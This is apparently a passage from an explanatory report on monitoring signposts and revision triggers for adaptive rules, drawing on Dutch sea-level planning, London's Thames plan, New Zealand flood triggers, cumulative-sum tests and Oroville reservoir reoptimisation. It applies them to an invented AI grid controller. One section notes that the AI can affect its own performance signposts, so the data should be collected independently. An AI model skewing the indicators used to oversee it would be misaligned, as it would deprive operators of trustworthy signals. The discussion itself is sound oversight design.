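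The Delta Programme's *Signal Group* page lists members from the national weather, statistics, environmental assessment, public health and social research institutes, the water research institute Deltares, Wageningen University and the national water authority. The infrastructure ministry sends an observer. Haasnoot and van ’t Klooster are members and van Alphen worked on the Commissioner's staff, so their account comes from insiders.

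Many of the signposts they chose come in pairs, with a second measure that signals earlier or helps to explain the first:

| Development | Main signpost | Additional signpost | Reason for adding it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sea-level rise | Projected rise on the Dutch coast | Measured global average | Less noise, so an earlier signal |
| Storm surges | Closures of storm surge barriers | Alarms for a possible closure | Alarms are more frequent |
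| River flow | Projected extremes on the Rhine and Meuse | Flows in ten north-west European rivers | Combining rivers makes a trend easier to detect |
| Drought | Largest rain shortfall each year | Number of sprinkler installations | Shows how farmers see drought and adapt to it |
| Salt water | How often freshwater intakes close | Highest salt level at the intakes | Salt is what forces the closures |

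The barrier that protects Rotterdam shows why the alarms are useful. Its designers expected it to close about once every ten years. *Uncertain Accelerated Sea-Level Rise, Potential Consequences, and Adaptive Strategies in The Netherlands* (van Alphen, Haasnoot and Diermanse, 2022) estimates that it would close three times a year after 1 metre of sea-level rise and 30 times a year after 1.5 metres. Anyone tracking this change by counting closures today might wait a decade for the next data point.

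The system worked less well in practice than planned. The external evaluation *Resultaten externe evaluatie Signaalgroep Deltaprogramma en aanbevelingen voor vervolg* (Petersen and van Popering-Verkerk, 2022) found that the group never systematically monitored the eight indicators that the programme had announced in 2018. People involved said that a fixed list had proved too rigid to keep up with events. Many also regarded membership as volunteer work, done alongside their normal jobs. In a survey of the Dutch water community, two-thirds of respondents did not know the group, though only about 4% of those invited replied.

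Petersen became the group's chair in January 2024. That March the Commissioner broadened its scope beyond science and engineering, set up a small core group and introduced multi-year planning. Deltaprogramma (2024) records a further decision to explain, where possible, what each signal means for the regional programmes.

### The warning about sea level

The group's best-known signal came in 2017, when it advised the Commissioner to pay more attention to a possible acceleration of sea-level rise. The experts were reacting to new research on the Antarctic ice sheet, which a dashboard of measurements would not have shown. No signpost had crossed its threshold.

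The Commissioner ordered a study of the consequences that year. It suggested that the coast could need twenty times as much sand as today, according to De Ingenieur's *Accelerated sea level rise poses a major challenge to the Dutch delta*. The speed of sea level rise matters as much as its height. Van Alphen and colleagues calculate that a structure built to withstand 50 centimetres of rise would last 65 years at present, but only ten at the end of the century under very high emissions.

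The ministry had strongly doubted whether such a weak signal justified reconsidering any decisions, but in 2019 the minister and the Commissioner began a six-year research programme. Some of Petersen and van Popering-Verkerk's interviewees credited the Signal Group with the programme, while others said it was already being prepared, so the group's influence is uncertain.

Ministerie van Infrastructuur en Waterstaat's *Afronding Kennisprogramma zeespiegelstijging* (2026) concludes that the present Dutch strategy of dikes and closable barriers can technically cope with at least 3 metres of sea-level rise, given enough space, sand, money and workers. Sea-level rise does not yet require a change of strategy. Other tipping points come at much smaller rises. From 0.4 metres, gravity will no longer drain enough water into the sea at IJmuiden, and pumps will have to take over completely. The same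 will happen from 0.8 to 1 metre at the Afsluitdijk, the dam that closes off the country's largest lake.

The researchers deliberately expressed these limits in metres rather than years. The ministry also commissioned a separate report on when decisions must be made. ENW, a network of flood safety experts, reviews that report in its advice *Tijdlijnen Kennisprogramma Zeespiegelstijging* (2026).

The warning therefore led to research and some precautions, such as protecting sand reserves and updating the land set aside for wider dikes, but not to a new flood strategy. That seems sensible given a weak signal, since research costs little compared with rebuilding a coastline.

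Later findings have also supported the decision to monitor the global average sea level. In 2022, van Alphen and colleagues wrote that global sea-level rise had accelerated to about 4 millimetres a year, but that natural variation made any acceleration hard to establish on the Dutch coast. By June 2026, Kennisprogramma Zeespiegelstijging's *Zeespiegelstijging en Nederland* (2026) had reported acceleration there too.

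Another signal, low river flow, may need action sooner. Signaalgroep Deltaprogramma (2024) combined records from ten rivers and found a strong fall in low flows since the mid-1990s. The Rhine's average summer flow already seems to be at or below the bottom of the range that a dry scenario projected for 2050. The group advised investigating whether to revise the scenarios and bring freshwater measures forward. It also warned that people taking more water from the rivers may explain part of the fall. If so, the signpost measures water use as well as climate change.

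### London's Thames Estuary 2100 plan

The Dutch team first produced two long lists of signposts, and reviewers asked for an overview. The team drew on the ten indicators in Thames Estuary 2100, the plan for protecting London from tidal floods, and separated the signposts that users need to know from those that only help analysts.

The Environment Agency, which manages flood risk in England, published the London plan in 2012. Its indicators include causes of flooding, such as average sea level, surge height and river flow, as well as the condition of the defences, the operation of the Thames Barrier, new development and public attitudes to flood risk. The agency checks them every five years and reviews the whole plan every ten. In 2023, after the first full review, it moved the deadline for raising defences upstream of the barrier from 2065 to 2050. The updated plan also calls for a decision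 by 2040 on how to protect London after 2070.

London's fixed reviews and short list of indicators make monitoring harder to forget. The Dutch group has more freedom to follow surprising research, but its indicators went unmonitored. An operator can combine the two approaches by keeping a short compulsory list and paying someone to read widely.

London's indicators need interpretation too. The Thames Barrier closed 50 times in the winter of 2013–14, far more often than usual, but mostly to keep the tide out while the swollen river drained. Anyone using closures as a simple measure of sea level would have misread the increase.

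### Signposts for an AI controller

Monitoring for an AI that schedules reserves or doses chemicals should cover a similar mix of causes and results. The AI can affect several of the signposts below, so someone independent of it should collect the data.

| Signpost | Kind | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Inputs outside the training range | Environment | A new relationship between familiar inputs and the outcome |
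| Forecast error | Performance | Problems confined to certain hours or weather |
| How often the AI hits a safety limit | Performance | Bad decisions well within the limits |
| How often operators override the AI | Performance | Mistakes that operators don't notice |
| Outside drivers, such as new solar capacity | Environment | Causes that nobody listed |

Unfamiliar *inputs* give the fastest warning, because the operator can detect them before knowing whether the AI's decision was right. The measure should compare combinations of inputs, not just single readings, with the training data. It will also flag many unfamiliar but harmless inputs, and it may miss changes such as heat pumps raising demand at familiar temperatures.

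*Forecast error* would reveal the heat pumps, but a single average can hide a serious problem. Suppose the standard deviation of the invented grid's errors stays at 300 megawatts in two-thirds of hours and rises to 420 in the rest, when solar output is hard to predict. The standard deviation over all hours is then about 345 megawatts, below the tipping point of 356, and an operator relying on it would expect about 40 short hours a year. The actual number would be about 55, over the limit of 50. The operator should therefore measure both the bias and the spread of the errors separately for day and night and for different kinds of weather.

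*Safety limits* pose the same problem as Rotterdam's barrier, because a well-designed system rarely reaches them. Counting near misses helps. On the invented grid, errors now use up more than 600 of the 900 megawatts of reserve in about 17 hours a month, and at the tipping point they would do so in about 34. That change is much easier to notice than a rise in shortages from one hour a month to four, because a single bad evening could account for all four hours. Counting near misses still wouldn't reveal a dosing system that wastes chemicals every day without approaching any limit.

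Overrides draw on operators' knowledge and on information the model lacks, but a change in the override rate is ambiguous. If the rate falls from 5% of decisions to 1%, the AI may have improved, or the operators may have stopped checking. A second person can find out which by reviewing a sample of the decisions that operators accepted. Operators should also record their reasons for each override, because ten overrides for the same faulty sensor indicate a different problem from ten unrelated ones.

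People can disagree with a system in ways its log doesn't record. The water company engineers who split their orders to avoid central approval never broke the spending limit, so counting breaches would not have revealed what they were doing. Similarly, a grid operator who distrusts the AI might add 200 megawatts to the demand figure it receives instead of overriding its answer. Hermans and colleagues warn that monitoring only the signposts chosen in advance can create "designed blindness", and they recommend that the people who carry out a plan help evaluate it. For an AI controller, that could be as simple as asking the night shift every month what they have had to work around.

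### From solar applications to forecast errors

*Outside drivers* can give the longest warning, provided that the operator knows how they affect the rule. Suppose engineers on the invented grid find that the standard deviation of forecast error rises by 10 megawatts for every 250 megawatts of new solar. It is 300 megawatts today and the tipping point is 356, so the rule can bear

(356 − 300) ÷ 10 × 250 = 1,400 megawatts of new solar

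If 1,000 megawatts of panels connect each year, the error grows by 40 megawatts a year, as calculated earlier. A revision takes 18 months, and 1,500 megawatts would connect in that time. Counting panels as they connect would therefore give too little warning, even if the operator began the revision on the first day.

Solar developers have to apply for a connection before they build. If they apply two years ahead, the operator gets two years' notice of the 1,400th megawatt, which is enough to cover the 18 months. Some projects will fall through, so the operator also needs to know what share of the proposed capacity usually gets built. 1,400 megawatts of new solar corresponds to about 2,330 megawatts of applications if 60% gets built, but only about 1,560 if 90% does.

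The weak point is the figure of 10 megawatts per 250, which is itself an assumption about the future. Engineers may have measured it correctly for the first 250 megawatts and still be wrong about the next thousand. Unrelated errors partly cancel out, so their squares add up rather than the errors themselves:

total error² = existing error² + solar error²

If errors at the new solar farms are also unrelated to one another, the squared solar error grows in proportion to capacity. If one bank of cloud covers all the farms, the solar error itself grows in proportion to capacity, so its square grows in proportion to capacity squared. The table compares both cases with the engineers' straight line, starting all three from the same measurement.

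| How errors grow | Error after 250 MW | Error after 500 MW | New solar at the tipping point |
|---|---|---|---|
| Straight line | 310 MW | 320 MW | 1,400 MW |
| Solar farms err independently | 310 MW | 320 MW | About 1,500 MW |
| Solar farms err together | 310 MW | 338 MW | About 610 MW |

In the last case the rule fails after about seven months instead of 17. Measurements alone may not reveal the difference soon enough. Connecting 500 megawatts takes six months, and an estimate from six months of daily errors has a standard error of about 17 megawatts, nearly as large as the gap between 320 and 338. The operator should therefore also check where the farms are. The second row is probably the closer match for farms spread across the country, and the third for farms packed into one valley.

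The link can also change later. Batteries at solar farms or better cloud forecasts would weaken it, and the operator would then revise the rule too early. Small rooftop systems may not appear among the applications, and Germany's unexpected problem came from small systems. Each time another 250 megawatts connects, the operator should compare the measured error with the error predicted from the link. Forecast error still has to stay on the list, because new data centres could raise it above 356 megawatts even if no solar panels are added.

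## Setting the value that triggers a revision

Once an operator has chosen a signpost, somebody has to decide how far it can move before a revision must begin. If the trigger value is too low, ordinary noise will set off unnecessary revisions, and if it is too high, the revised rule will arrive after the old one has failed. With a noisy signpost and a long lead time, there may be no value that avoids both mistakes. Anyone planning to rely on the trigger can check for this beforehand with a short calculation.

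### Working backwards from the tipping point

A revision must begin at least one lead time before the rule reaches its tipping point. If the signpost grows steadily, the last safe value is

tipping point − yearly growth × lead time

On the invented grid, the standard deviation of forecast errors is 300 megawatts, it grows by 40 a year, and the 900-megawatt reserve fails at 356. With the 18-month lead time assumed so far, the last safe value is 356 − 60 = 296 megawatts. That is below today's level, so no trigger can help. Suppose, then, that the operator agrees the tests and paperwork in advance and cuts the lead time to six months:

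356 − 40 × 0.5 = 336 megawatts

Errors would reach that level in about 11 months.

The lead time includes meetings, contracts, testing and approval. An engineer who counts only the weeks needed to retrain a model will set the trigger about 3 megawatts too high for every month left out.

The growth rate is a forecast and may be wrong. At 80 megawatts a year the last safe value would be 316, and at 20 it would be 346. If the operator chooses 336 and growth turns out to be 80, the rule will fail three months after the trigger fires, with the revision half finished. A cautious operator would use the fastest plausible growth rate and accept more false alarms.

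### False alarms and late alarms

If the operator could read the standard deviation off a dial, 336 megawatts would be a good trigger value. In practice the operator has to estimate it from recent errors. Errors in neighbouring hours tend to resemble each other, so suppose the operator uses only one error a day and that these are independent. The standard error of the estimate is then roughly the standard deviation divided by √(2*n*), where *n* is the number of days. For 90 days it is

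300 ÷ √180 ≈ 22 megawatts

Even if nothing has changed, the estimate will exceed 336 in about 5% of 90-day windows. With four separate windows a year, that means a false alarm in about 20% of years. Checking a rolling window every day would produce more false alarms.

A one-year average has a standard error of about 11 megawatts and would almost never exceed 336 by chance. But under steady growth it shows roughly the level of six months ago, which is 20 megawatts too low. When it reaches 336, the true figure is 356, which is the tipping point, so the trigger leaves no lead time.

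The operator could lower the trigger to make up for the lag and the noise. The table shows the effect. An alarm is "false" if the reading from a single window reaches the trigger while the true standard deviation is still 300. It is "late" if the true standard deviation has reached 336 but the reading from the latest window is still below the trigger.

| Trigger (MW) | 90-day window: false | 90-day window: late | One-year window: false | One-year window: late |
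|---|---|---|---|---|
| 300 | 48% | 11% | 49% | 9% |
| 310 | 31% | 21% | 18% | 31% |
| 320 | 18% | 35% | 4% | 64% |
| 336 | 5% | 60% | 0.1% | 96% |

The figures for late alarms are slightly pessimistic, because the alarm might already have fired in an earlier window. Even so, the trade-off between late and false alarms is poor. To have about a 90% chance of firing in time, either trigger would have to be close to 300 megawatts, today's value, and it would then fire needlessly about half the time.

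The standard error would probably be larger with real data. If the weather came in five-day spells with similar errors, 90 days would contain only about 18 independent observations, and the standard error would rise from 22 megawatts to 50.

### Weighing the two mistakes

The right trigger depends on how much harm each mistake does. If growth and no growth were equally likely, and a late revision did as much harm as a needless one, the best trigger in the table would be around 310 megawatts for either window. If a late revision did twice as much harm, the best trigger would be 300 megawatts. Weighing these harms is partly a political choice, because the operator pays for a needless revision while customers suffer the blackout from a late one.

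Researchers worked through the same problem for the Afsluitdijk dam in the Netherlands. They imagined that around 2050 the dam's managers would raise it if the expected frequency of failure exceeded once in 5,000 years. If the frequency fell below once in 12,000 years, the managers would remove part of the dam's outer core and make room for nature. The researchers modelled the readings each signpost would give under present conditions and at each tipping point. For every possible trigger value, they calculated how often the managers would act needlessly and how often they would miss a real need to act.

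One signpost, the rate of sea-level rise averaged over ten years, gave a clear signal when faster sea-level rise caused the danger but was almost useless when stronger storm surges did. The highest water level each year, averaged over 20 years, worked for both. The trigger value with the lowest combined cost of the two mistakes was between 2.3 and 2.6 metres, depending on the cause.

The same signpost could not reliably show that the dam had become safer than expected, because safer conditions looked too much like the present. Adding four neighbouring measuring stations helped considerably, but the researchers treated the stations as independent even though one storm can raise the water at all five.

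The analysis shows that some signposts have no good trigger value, and that planners can discover this in advance. But it only tested whether a signpost detects a tipping point that has already arrived. Giving several years' warning is harder, especially with a 20-year average, which lags a steady trend by about ten years.

### The cumulative-sum test

A 90-day window gives an error from 89 days ago the same weight as yesterday's and ignores one from 91 days ago. The *cumulative-sum test*, which the Cambridge statistician E. S. Page proposed in 1954, makes better use of the data. The operator describes how errors are distributed before and after the change, which for the grid means normal distributions with standard deviations of 300 and 356 megawatts. Each day's error then gets a score *Z*, the logarithm of how likely that error is after the change divided by how likely it is before. The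 test keeps a running total *W*, which starts at zero and never goes below it:

*W* today = max(0, *W* yesterday + *Z* today)

The alarm sounds when *W* reaches a chosen level, *h*. For the grid, the score works out as

*Z* = 0.145 × (error ÷ 300)² − 0.171

An error of 100 megawatts scores −0.155 and an error of 600 scores +0.409. While the standard deviation is 300, the average score is −0.026, so the total keeps falling back to zero. At 356, the average is +0.033 and the total climbs. Statisticians call this +0.033 the *information* per observation. Without the reset to zero, years without a change would build up a large negative total, which a real change would first have to cancel out.

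*h* controls both false alarms and delay. *Beyond boundaries* (2024), a review of the work of the statistician Gary Lorden, sets out the proof he published in 1971. Imagine starting a new test every day, each adding up the scores from that day onwards without any reset. If nothing has changed, each of these tests has at most a probability of e^(−*h*) of ever reaching *h*. Page's test sounds the alarm when the first of them succeeds, and Lorden showed that the average time to a false alarm is then at least e^*h* observations. After a real change, the average delay is roughly

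delay = *h* ÷ information per observation

Lorden also proved that, when false alarms are rare, no test with the same limit on false alarms can do much better in the worst case.

Suppose the operator will accept one false alarm in ten years, or about 3,650 days. The natural logarithm of 3,650 is 8.2, so *h* = 8.2 is high enough. If the standard deviation jumped from 300 to 356 megawatts, the delay would be 8.2 ÷ 0.033 ≈ 250 days, longer than the six-month lead time.

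That figure is cautious, because e^*h* is only a minimum. *Real-time financial surveillance via quickest change-point detection methods* (Pepelyshev and Polunchenko, 2015) gives more accurate formulas that account for how far the total overshoots *h*. For the grid, these formulas imply that *h* = 8.2 would produce a false alarm only about once in 500 years. If one false alarm in ten years were allowed, *h* could be about 4.3, and the delay would fall to roughly 110 days. But a jump to 356 puts the rule at its tipping point on the first day, and the revised rule would still arrive more than nine months later.

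When growth is gradual, the total does not tend to climb until the standard deviation passes about 326 megawatts, which takes nearly eight months at 40 megawatts a year. Three months later the standard deviation reaches 336, the last safe value. The test may well not have triggered by then, because it takes 110 days to detect even a sudden jump to 356. The operator could tune the test to a smaller change, but it would then take about seven months to detect a jump to 336 at the same rate of false alarms.

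*Sequential (Quickest) Change Detection* (Xie, Zou and colleagues, 2021) gives an example in which the average of a series of daily measurements shifts by a tenth of a standard deviation on day 500. The shift is invisible on a graph, but the test detects it after 60 days with the threshold *h* set to 2. Lowering *h* to 1 would have sped up detection but caused a false alarm on day 112. This was a single run, and a lucky one, since the average delay for such a small shift would be about 250 days.

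The test also depends on the two distributions being right. Wang and Xie (2022) warn in *Sequential change-point detection* that the test performs worse the further these distributions are from the true ones. If the grid's errors had the same standard deviation as a normal distribution and more extreme values, the average score would not change, but occasional huge errors would push the total over *h* far more often than the formula predicts. This is a reason to choose an *h* well above 4.3, or to set it by running the test on old data.

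Often nobody knows how large the change will be. Wang and Xie describe running several cumulative-sum tests side by side, each tuned to a different change. Other versions estimate the new distribution as the data arrive. *Adaptive Sequential Change Detection using Mixtures of Predictive Distributions* (2026) analyses a recent version and shows that the estimation errors add little to the delay when *h* is high, though this isn't guaranteed when *h* is low.

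A monitor on a power grid may run for years and sound several false alarms before anything changes. Pepelyshev and Polunchenko recommend a related test for this situation, the Shiryaev–Roberts procedure. It adds up the evidence for every date the change could have started, whereas Page's test uses only the most likely date. If the distributions before and after the change are known, the procedure has the shortest possible average delay in this setting. In a trial on financial data it seemed only slightly better than Page's test, so the choice between them matters much less than the choice of signpost.

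### Making room for a trigger

Growth of 36 megawatts is too little to measure reliably in 11 months, so better statistics can't fix the grid's trigger. The operator can improve the odds in three ways: by shortening the lead time, holding more reserve, or monitoring an indicator that changes earlier.

The next table compares the first two. In each row the operator uses a one-year window and sets the trigger low enough that it has about a 90% chance of firing in time, assuming growth of 40 megawatts a year.

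| Plan | Tipping point | Last safe value | Trigger | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 900 MW reserve, six-month lead time | 356 MW | 336 MW | 301 MW | Nearly one year in two |
| 900 MW reserve, two-month lead time | 356 MW | 349 MW | 314 MW | About one year in ten |
| 1,012 MW reserve, six-month lead time | 400 MW | 380 MW | 343 MW | Less than one year in 10,000 |

Cutting the lead time from six months to two makes an almost useless trigger tolerable. The extra reserve helps even more and costs about $4.9 million a year. A fixed margin and an adaptive rule therefore work well together, because the margin gives the operator time to learn whether the change is real.

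The third option is to count applications for new solar farms, which give two years' notice and don't need to be estimated from noisy forecast errors. Under the linear relationship between solar capacity and forecast errors, the last safe value of 336 megawatts corresponds to 900 megawatts of new solar. A forecast-error trigger is still useful for checking that relationship.

### Small floods as a warning of large ones

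New Zealand's coastal planners have a similar problem. Damaging floods are too rare to count, but a rising sea lifts every tide, so minor floods become common before major ones do. A method by Scott Stephens of the research institute NIWA uses minor floods as a warning. It is included in *Supporting decision making through adaptive tools in a changing climate* (Lawrence, Bell and colleagues, 2020), a guide for local councils.

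Stephens defined three water levels by how likely the sea is to reach each in a given year at today's average sea level. He then used projections of sea-level rise at six sites to estimate when the sea would begin to reach each level five times in ten years.

| Stage | Yearly chance today | Median start of the ten-year period |
|---|---|---|
| Early signal, when planning begins | 20% | 2030 |
| Trigger, when a decision is due | 5% | 2043 |
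| Tipping point | 1% | 2054 |

The guide warns that the decade or so between the trigger and the tipping point may be too short for a major change such as relocating a community. The margin could be much smaller, because the dates mark the start of each ten-year period and a council that waited to count all five floods might not confirm the trigger until the early 2050s. Councils could gain time by choosing a lower water level as the trigger, but this would increase the risk of acting decades too soon.

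The ranges of possible dates also overlap. Stephens had high confidence that the early signal would come before the tipping point but only medium confidence that the trigger would. He concluded that councils also need social and economic signals, such as the withdrawal of insurance.

Trigger values that suit one place may not suit another. On coasts where tides cause most of the high water, such as Zanzibar's, a small rise in sea level makes both minor and major floods much more frequent, so the three stages arrive close together. On coasts with large storm surges, such as the one at Galveston, Texas, the stages come later and their date ranges overlap more. Similarly, a trigger value copied from another grid may not suit an operator's own, because the right value depends on how quickly small problems turn into large ones on each grid.

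### Lasting change or natural variability

River floods are harder to use as a signpost than coastal floods because the underlying trend is less clear. Elsewhere in the same guide, Daniel Collins tested triggers in 24 climate simulations covering 43,862 river locations across New Zealand. The tipping point was a 50% increase in the average size of each year's largest flood. The candidate triggers were increases of 10% to 40%, measured over 20 years.

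A 40% increase, combined with a strict statistical test, was the most reliable trigger. But when a river reached its tipping point, the trigger usually fired at the same time and so gave no warning. In most regions, false alarms outnumbered useful early ones. The trigger still scored better than chance overall, mainly because it did not fire for the many rivers that never reached their tipping point. Lawrence and colleagues conclude that this kind of trigger should not be the only basis for a decision.

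A 40% trigger is so close to a 50% tipping point that some of this failure was inevitable. The lower triggers left more room before the tipping point but were less reliable, because natural variation alone can change a 20-year average enough to reach them.

Drought and flood can give very different results even on the same rivers. Chen and Herman (2024), in *Detection Time for Nonstationary Reservoir System Performance*, simulated eight reservoirs in northern California to the end of the century. They combined 97 climate projections with 36 land-use projections to make 3,492 scenarios, all with fixed operating rules. In each scenario, they tested whether performance over a moving 30-year window was significantly worse than in 1951–2000.

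| Share of scenarios with a detected change | Water supply | Flooding |
|---|---|---|
| At some point in the projection | 85% | 35% |
| Still present at the end | 73% | 13% |

Supply usually declined steadily, so once the test had detected a change, it generally kept detecting it. Flood signals often disappeared, because a cluster of large floods would enter the 30-year window, look like a new climate, and then drop out. A manager who rebuilt a dam at the first flood signal would often have been responding to a chance cluster of floods.

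Even changes in water supply were slow to detect, with a median first detection in 2058. Detection tended to come earlier in the scenarios that ended with the worst supply, which is reassuring. Failing to detect a change in floods is not evidence of safety, because in some scenarios natural variability made severe floods hard to distinguish from the past.

Chen and Herman also had to correct for each year's effect on the next. A reservoir that ends a dry year nearly empty starts the next year short of water, so a single drought can look like several independent pieces of evidence. Without the correction, the test generally flagged changes in water supply earlier, and some of these would have been false alarms. An AI operator faces the same problem if one faulty weather forecast produces 24 bad hours, which are closer to one observation than to 24.

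They then trained a simple statistical model to predict future detections from recent performance. For water supply, it was good at predicting whether a change would appear within the next few decades but poor at predicting exactly when. That might be enough to start a feasibility study, but not to schedule construction.

Chen and Herman point out that a trigger doesn't always have to require statistical significance. If the action is cheap and reversible, such as holding slightly more reserve for a month, it may be worth taking on weak evidence. Raising a dam requires stronger evidence because the money can't be recovered if the next decade is wet.

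### Sudden changes

A method that follows a trend cannot anticipate a change that no trend precedes. Forecasters watching French electricity demand in February 2020 would have seen nothing unusual, and the lockdown began in March. The cumulative-sum test is designed for abrupt changes, but it can only detect them after they happen.

Suppose a group of data centres opens on the invented grid and the standard deviation jumps from 300 to 400 megawatts overnight. The test with *h* = 4.3 would detect the change in roughly 50 days, sooner than it would detect a jump to 356, because the evidence builds up faster. The revision would take another six months. Over those 232 days, the grid would be short of power for about 68 hours, more than the operator tolerates in a year.

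Some sudden changes have dates known in advance, because a data centre needs a grid connection and a new market rule needs a vote. For these, the operator can use an event as the trigger, for example by starting a revision whenever a customer larger than 200 megawatts signs a connection agreement. An event trigger has almost no noise and needs no statistical test. It fails if the operator has not listed the important event, or if many customers just under the size limit sign separately.

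When a change comes without notice, the operator needs a way to respond quickly, before a revision is finished. After an alarm, the operator could hold 1,012 megawatts of reserve, enough for a standard deviation of 400, while engineers investigate. At $5 per megawatt per hour, the extra 112 megawatts would cost about $13,000 a day, so the operator could respond to many false alarms for less than the cost of one needless revision.

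### Watching many signposts at once

Operators may want to add signposts to catch causes they would otherwise miss. But every new signpost is another chance of a false alarm. If 20 independent signposts each have a 5% chance of a false alarm in a quarter, the chance that at least one will fire is

1 − 0.95²⁰ ≈ 64%

Staff who investigate a false alarm most quarters will probably stop taking them seriously.

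The simplest correction is to make each test stricter. To keep the overall chance at about 5%, each signpost can have only a 0.25% chance of a false alarm. For the 90-day window of forecast errors, the trigger would have to rise to about 364 megawatts, which is above the tipping point. The cumulative-sum test is less affected, because the time between false alarms grows exponentially with *h*. Making false alarms 20 times rarer means adding the natural logarithm of 20, or about 3, to *h*. On the grid this would lengthen the delay by about 90 days, which is still a long time for an operator with 11 months to act.

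The operator could instead require two signposts to fire before a revision. With three independent signposts and a 5% false-alarm rate for each, the chance that at least two fire by mistake is about 0.7%. However, signposts on one grid are rarely independent, since a cold winter can raise forecast errors, overrides and near misses together. A real problem might also affect only one signpost. For example, faulty readings from a new type of meter could ruin the demand forecast without changing the other signposts.

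It is usually better for different signposts to lead to different responses. Lawrence and colleagues separate a signal, which starts planning, from a trigger, which calls for a decision. On the grid, a dozen signposts could each prompt an engineer to spend a day investigating, while only two, such as solar applications and forecast errors, could start a revision. The operator should choose those two and their trigger values before looking at the data, because someone who searches 20 graphs for a worrying trend will usually find one.

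## Building a rule that calls for its own revision

A trigger is useful only if a revision follows it, so designers can give the system two levels. The inner rule runs the equipment, while the outer rule monitors the signposts and starts a re-optimisation when one crosses its trigger value. Most of the research on this design concerns reservoirs, because a dam usually outlasts the climate and water demand its operating rules were written for.

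### The loop in five steps

1. *Observe.* The outer rule collects the latest signpost readings, such as the spread of forecast errors over the past year.
2. *Compare.* It checks each reading against its trigger value. If none has crossed, the inner rule stays as it is.
3. *Re-optimise.* If one has crossed, software computes new parameters for the inner rule from a recent window of data.
4. *Test.* Engineers run the old and new versions side by side in simulation, on data that played no part in step 3.
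5. *Install or reject.* If the new version does better and stays within the safety limits, it goes forward for approval. If not, the old version stays and engineers find out why the trigger fired.

The third step is easy to get wrong. Suppose the operator of the invented grid holds 1,012 megawatts of reserve and revises the rule when the standard deviation of a year's forecast errors reaches 343 megawatts. Keeping shortages to 50 hours a year takes a reserve of 2.53 standard deviations. If the software simply applies that formula to the past year, it gets

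2.53 × 343 ≈ 868 megawatts

The trigger fired because errors were growing, yet this revision would cut the reserve, because the old reserve included a margin for growth and the new one doesn't. The standard deviation grows by 40 megawatts a year, so a one-year average runs 20 megawatts behind, and the true value is already 363 megawatts when the trigger fires. It will be 383 when the revised rule starts work six months later, and with 868 megawatts of reserve the grid would then be short at a rate of about 103 hours a year. For the new reserve to last two years after installation, it has to cover the standard deviation 2.5 years after the trigger fires, which is 363 + 40 × 2.5 = 463 megawatts. That takes about 1,170 megawatts of reserve.

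A test on the past year's errors would not catch this mistake, because 868 megawatts is exactly right for that year. The test has to include the conditions under which the new rule will run.

Engineers can see what changes when they revise a single number, but retraining a neural network can alter its decisions in any situation, including ones unrelated to the trigger. A network retrained on a year without a severe frost might handle frost worse than its predecessor. The test in step 4 therefore needs a permanent collection of rare and difficult cases, and engineers should not drop a case merely because it is old.

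### Oroville Reservoir

Oroville is one of three large reservoirs in the foothills of California's Sierra Nevada. Its operators need empty space to catch winter floods and a full reservoir for the dry summer, so releasing water lowers the risk of flooding but raises the risk of shortage. Nobody knows which risk will grow faster. Cohen, Zeff and Herman (2021), in *How do the properties of training scenarios influence the robustness*, used 97 climate projections for the region, in which average river flow by the end of the century ranged from 50% below its historical level to 50% above it.

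In *Adaptation Triggers and Indicator Interpretability for Dynamic Reoptimization of Reservoir Control Policies*, Sunkara, Herman and Giuliani (2026) built a two-level rule for Oroville. The inner rule sets water releases based on storage, the day of the year and a five-day inflow forecast. The outer rule uses long-term climate and demand statistics and the reservoir's recent performance, which change more slowly. When these indicators cross their thresholds, software re-optimises the inner rule.

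Sunkara and colleagues optimised both levels at once by heuristic policy search, in which a computer tests many candidate rules in simulation, keeps those that perform well and varies them to produce new candidates. Optimising the levels together makes sense because the right trigger depends on how much change the inner rule can tolerate. On the invented grid, adding 112 megawatts of reserve raised the best trigger from 301 to 343 megawatts.

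The researchers trained the rules on some climate projections and tested them on others. The adaptive rules matched or outperformed the historical operating policy on every objective, and they also performed well on the test projections. The team has made its data and simulation code public, according to Politecnico di Milano's *New publication on adaptive reservoir management under climate change*, so others can check the result.

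The historical policy is a fairly weak baseline because its designers wrote it for a past climate. Outperforming it shows that triggered revision can improve on leaving a rule alone, but not that it improves on revising the rule every ten years. The held-out projections also came from the same collection as the training projections. Testing on them can reveal thresholds that suit only a few particular futures, but it can't reveal an error that all the climate models might share.

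Sunkara and colleagues used two techniques to find out what triggered the revisions. Shapley Additive Explanations (SHAP) estimates how much each of a rule's inputs contributed to a decision, and global sensitivity analysis varies the inputs together to see which ones change the output most. The main drivers were demand, flood cost and average annual flow, measured over different timescales. An operator can use these techniques to understand how the optimised rule behaves, but not to judge whether it is right to behave that way.

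Demand is a plausible driver. *Climate Adaptation as a Control Problem* (Herman, Quinn and colleagues, 2020), a review of research on adaptive water planning, reports that uncertainty about human behaviour mattered more than uncertainty about climate in most studies that compared them. Similarly, new data centres might matter more than the weather for an AI on a power grid.

Flood cost is more surprising, because Chen and Herman found that apparent changes in flooding in the same part of California were mostly due to chance and often reversed. The two findings are compatible because a change to a release rule is easy to reverse, so it can be justified by weaker evidence.

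A flood threshold learned from climate projections may also be too high. When Chen and Herman ran their reservoir model with 20 years of observed river flows, it produced less flooding than with any of the climate projections for the historical period. Either those 20 years were unusually dry or the projections contain too many floods. If the projections contain too many, real floods might seldom be bad enough to reach the outer rule's threshold, and revisions would come late.

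### What a needless revision costs

A false alarm does more damage if the software then re-optimises the rule on the data that set the alarm off. A period of data that crosses a trigger by chance is unusual, so the new rule will fit conditions that are about to disappear.

Suppose the true standard deviation on the invented grid is still 300 megawatts, but a 90-day reading exceeds the trigger of 336 by chance. Such readings average about 345 megawatts. At that average, the formula gives a reserve of 874 megawatts, when 759 would be enough to limit shortages to 50 hours a year. At $5 per megawatt per hour, the unnecessary 115 megawatts would cost about $5 million a year.

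This error is expensive but safe. Cutting the reserve after a calm spell is the dangerous error, and a safety limit can prevent it. Engineers can reduce both errors by testing the new rule on data collected after the alarm, though waiting for those data adds to the lead time.

### Revising at fixed intervals

An earlier version of the two-level design re-optimises the inner rule on set dates, with no other signpost to trigger a revision. The designer chooses how often to revise the rule and how many years of recent data to use. *Continuous re-optimization of reservoir policies as an adaptation to climate change* (2022) tests revision intervals of 1 to 20 years and data windows of 5 to 50 years for each reservoir in the river basin that contains Oroville. It measures each combination by its results in the years between revisions, using data the optimisation had not yet used.

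Water supply was more reliable with re-optimisation than in a simulation of the historical rules. That alone would not justify the method, since an operator can often supply more water by leaving less room for floodwater. The researchers describe the choice of interval and window as a trade-off between adapting quickly and adapting correctly.

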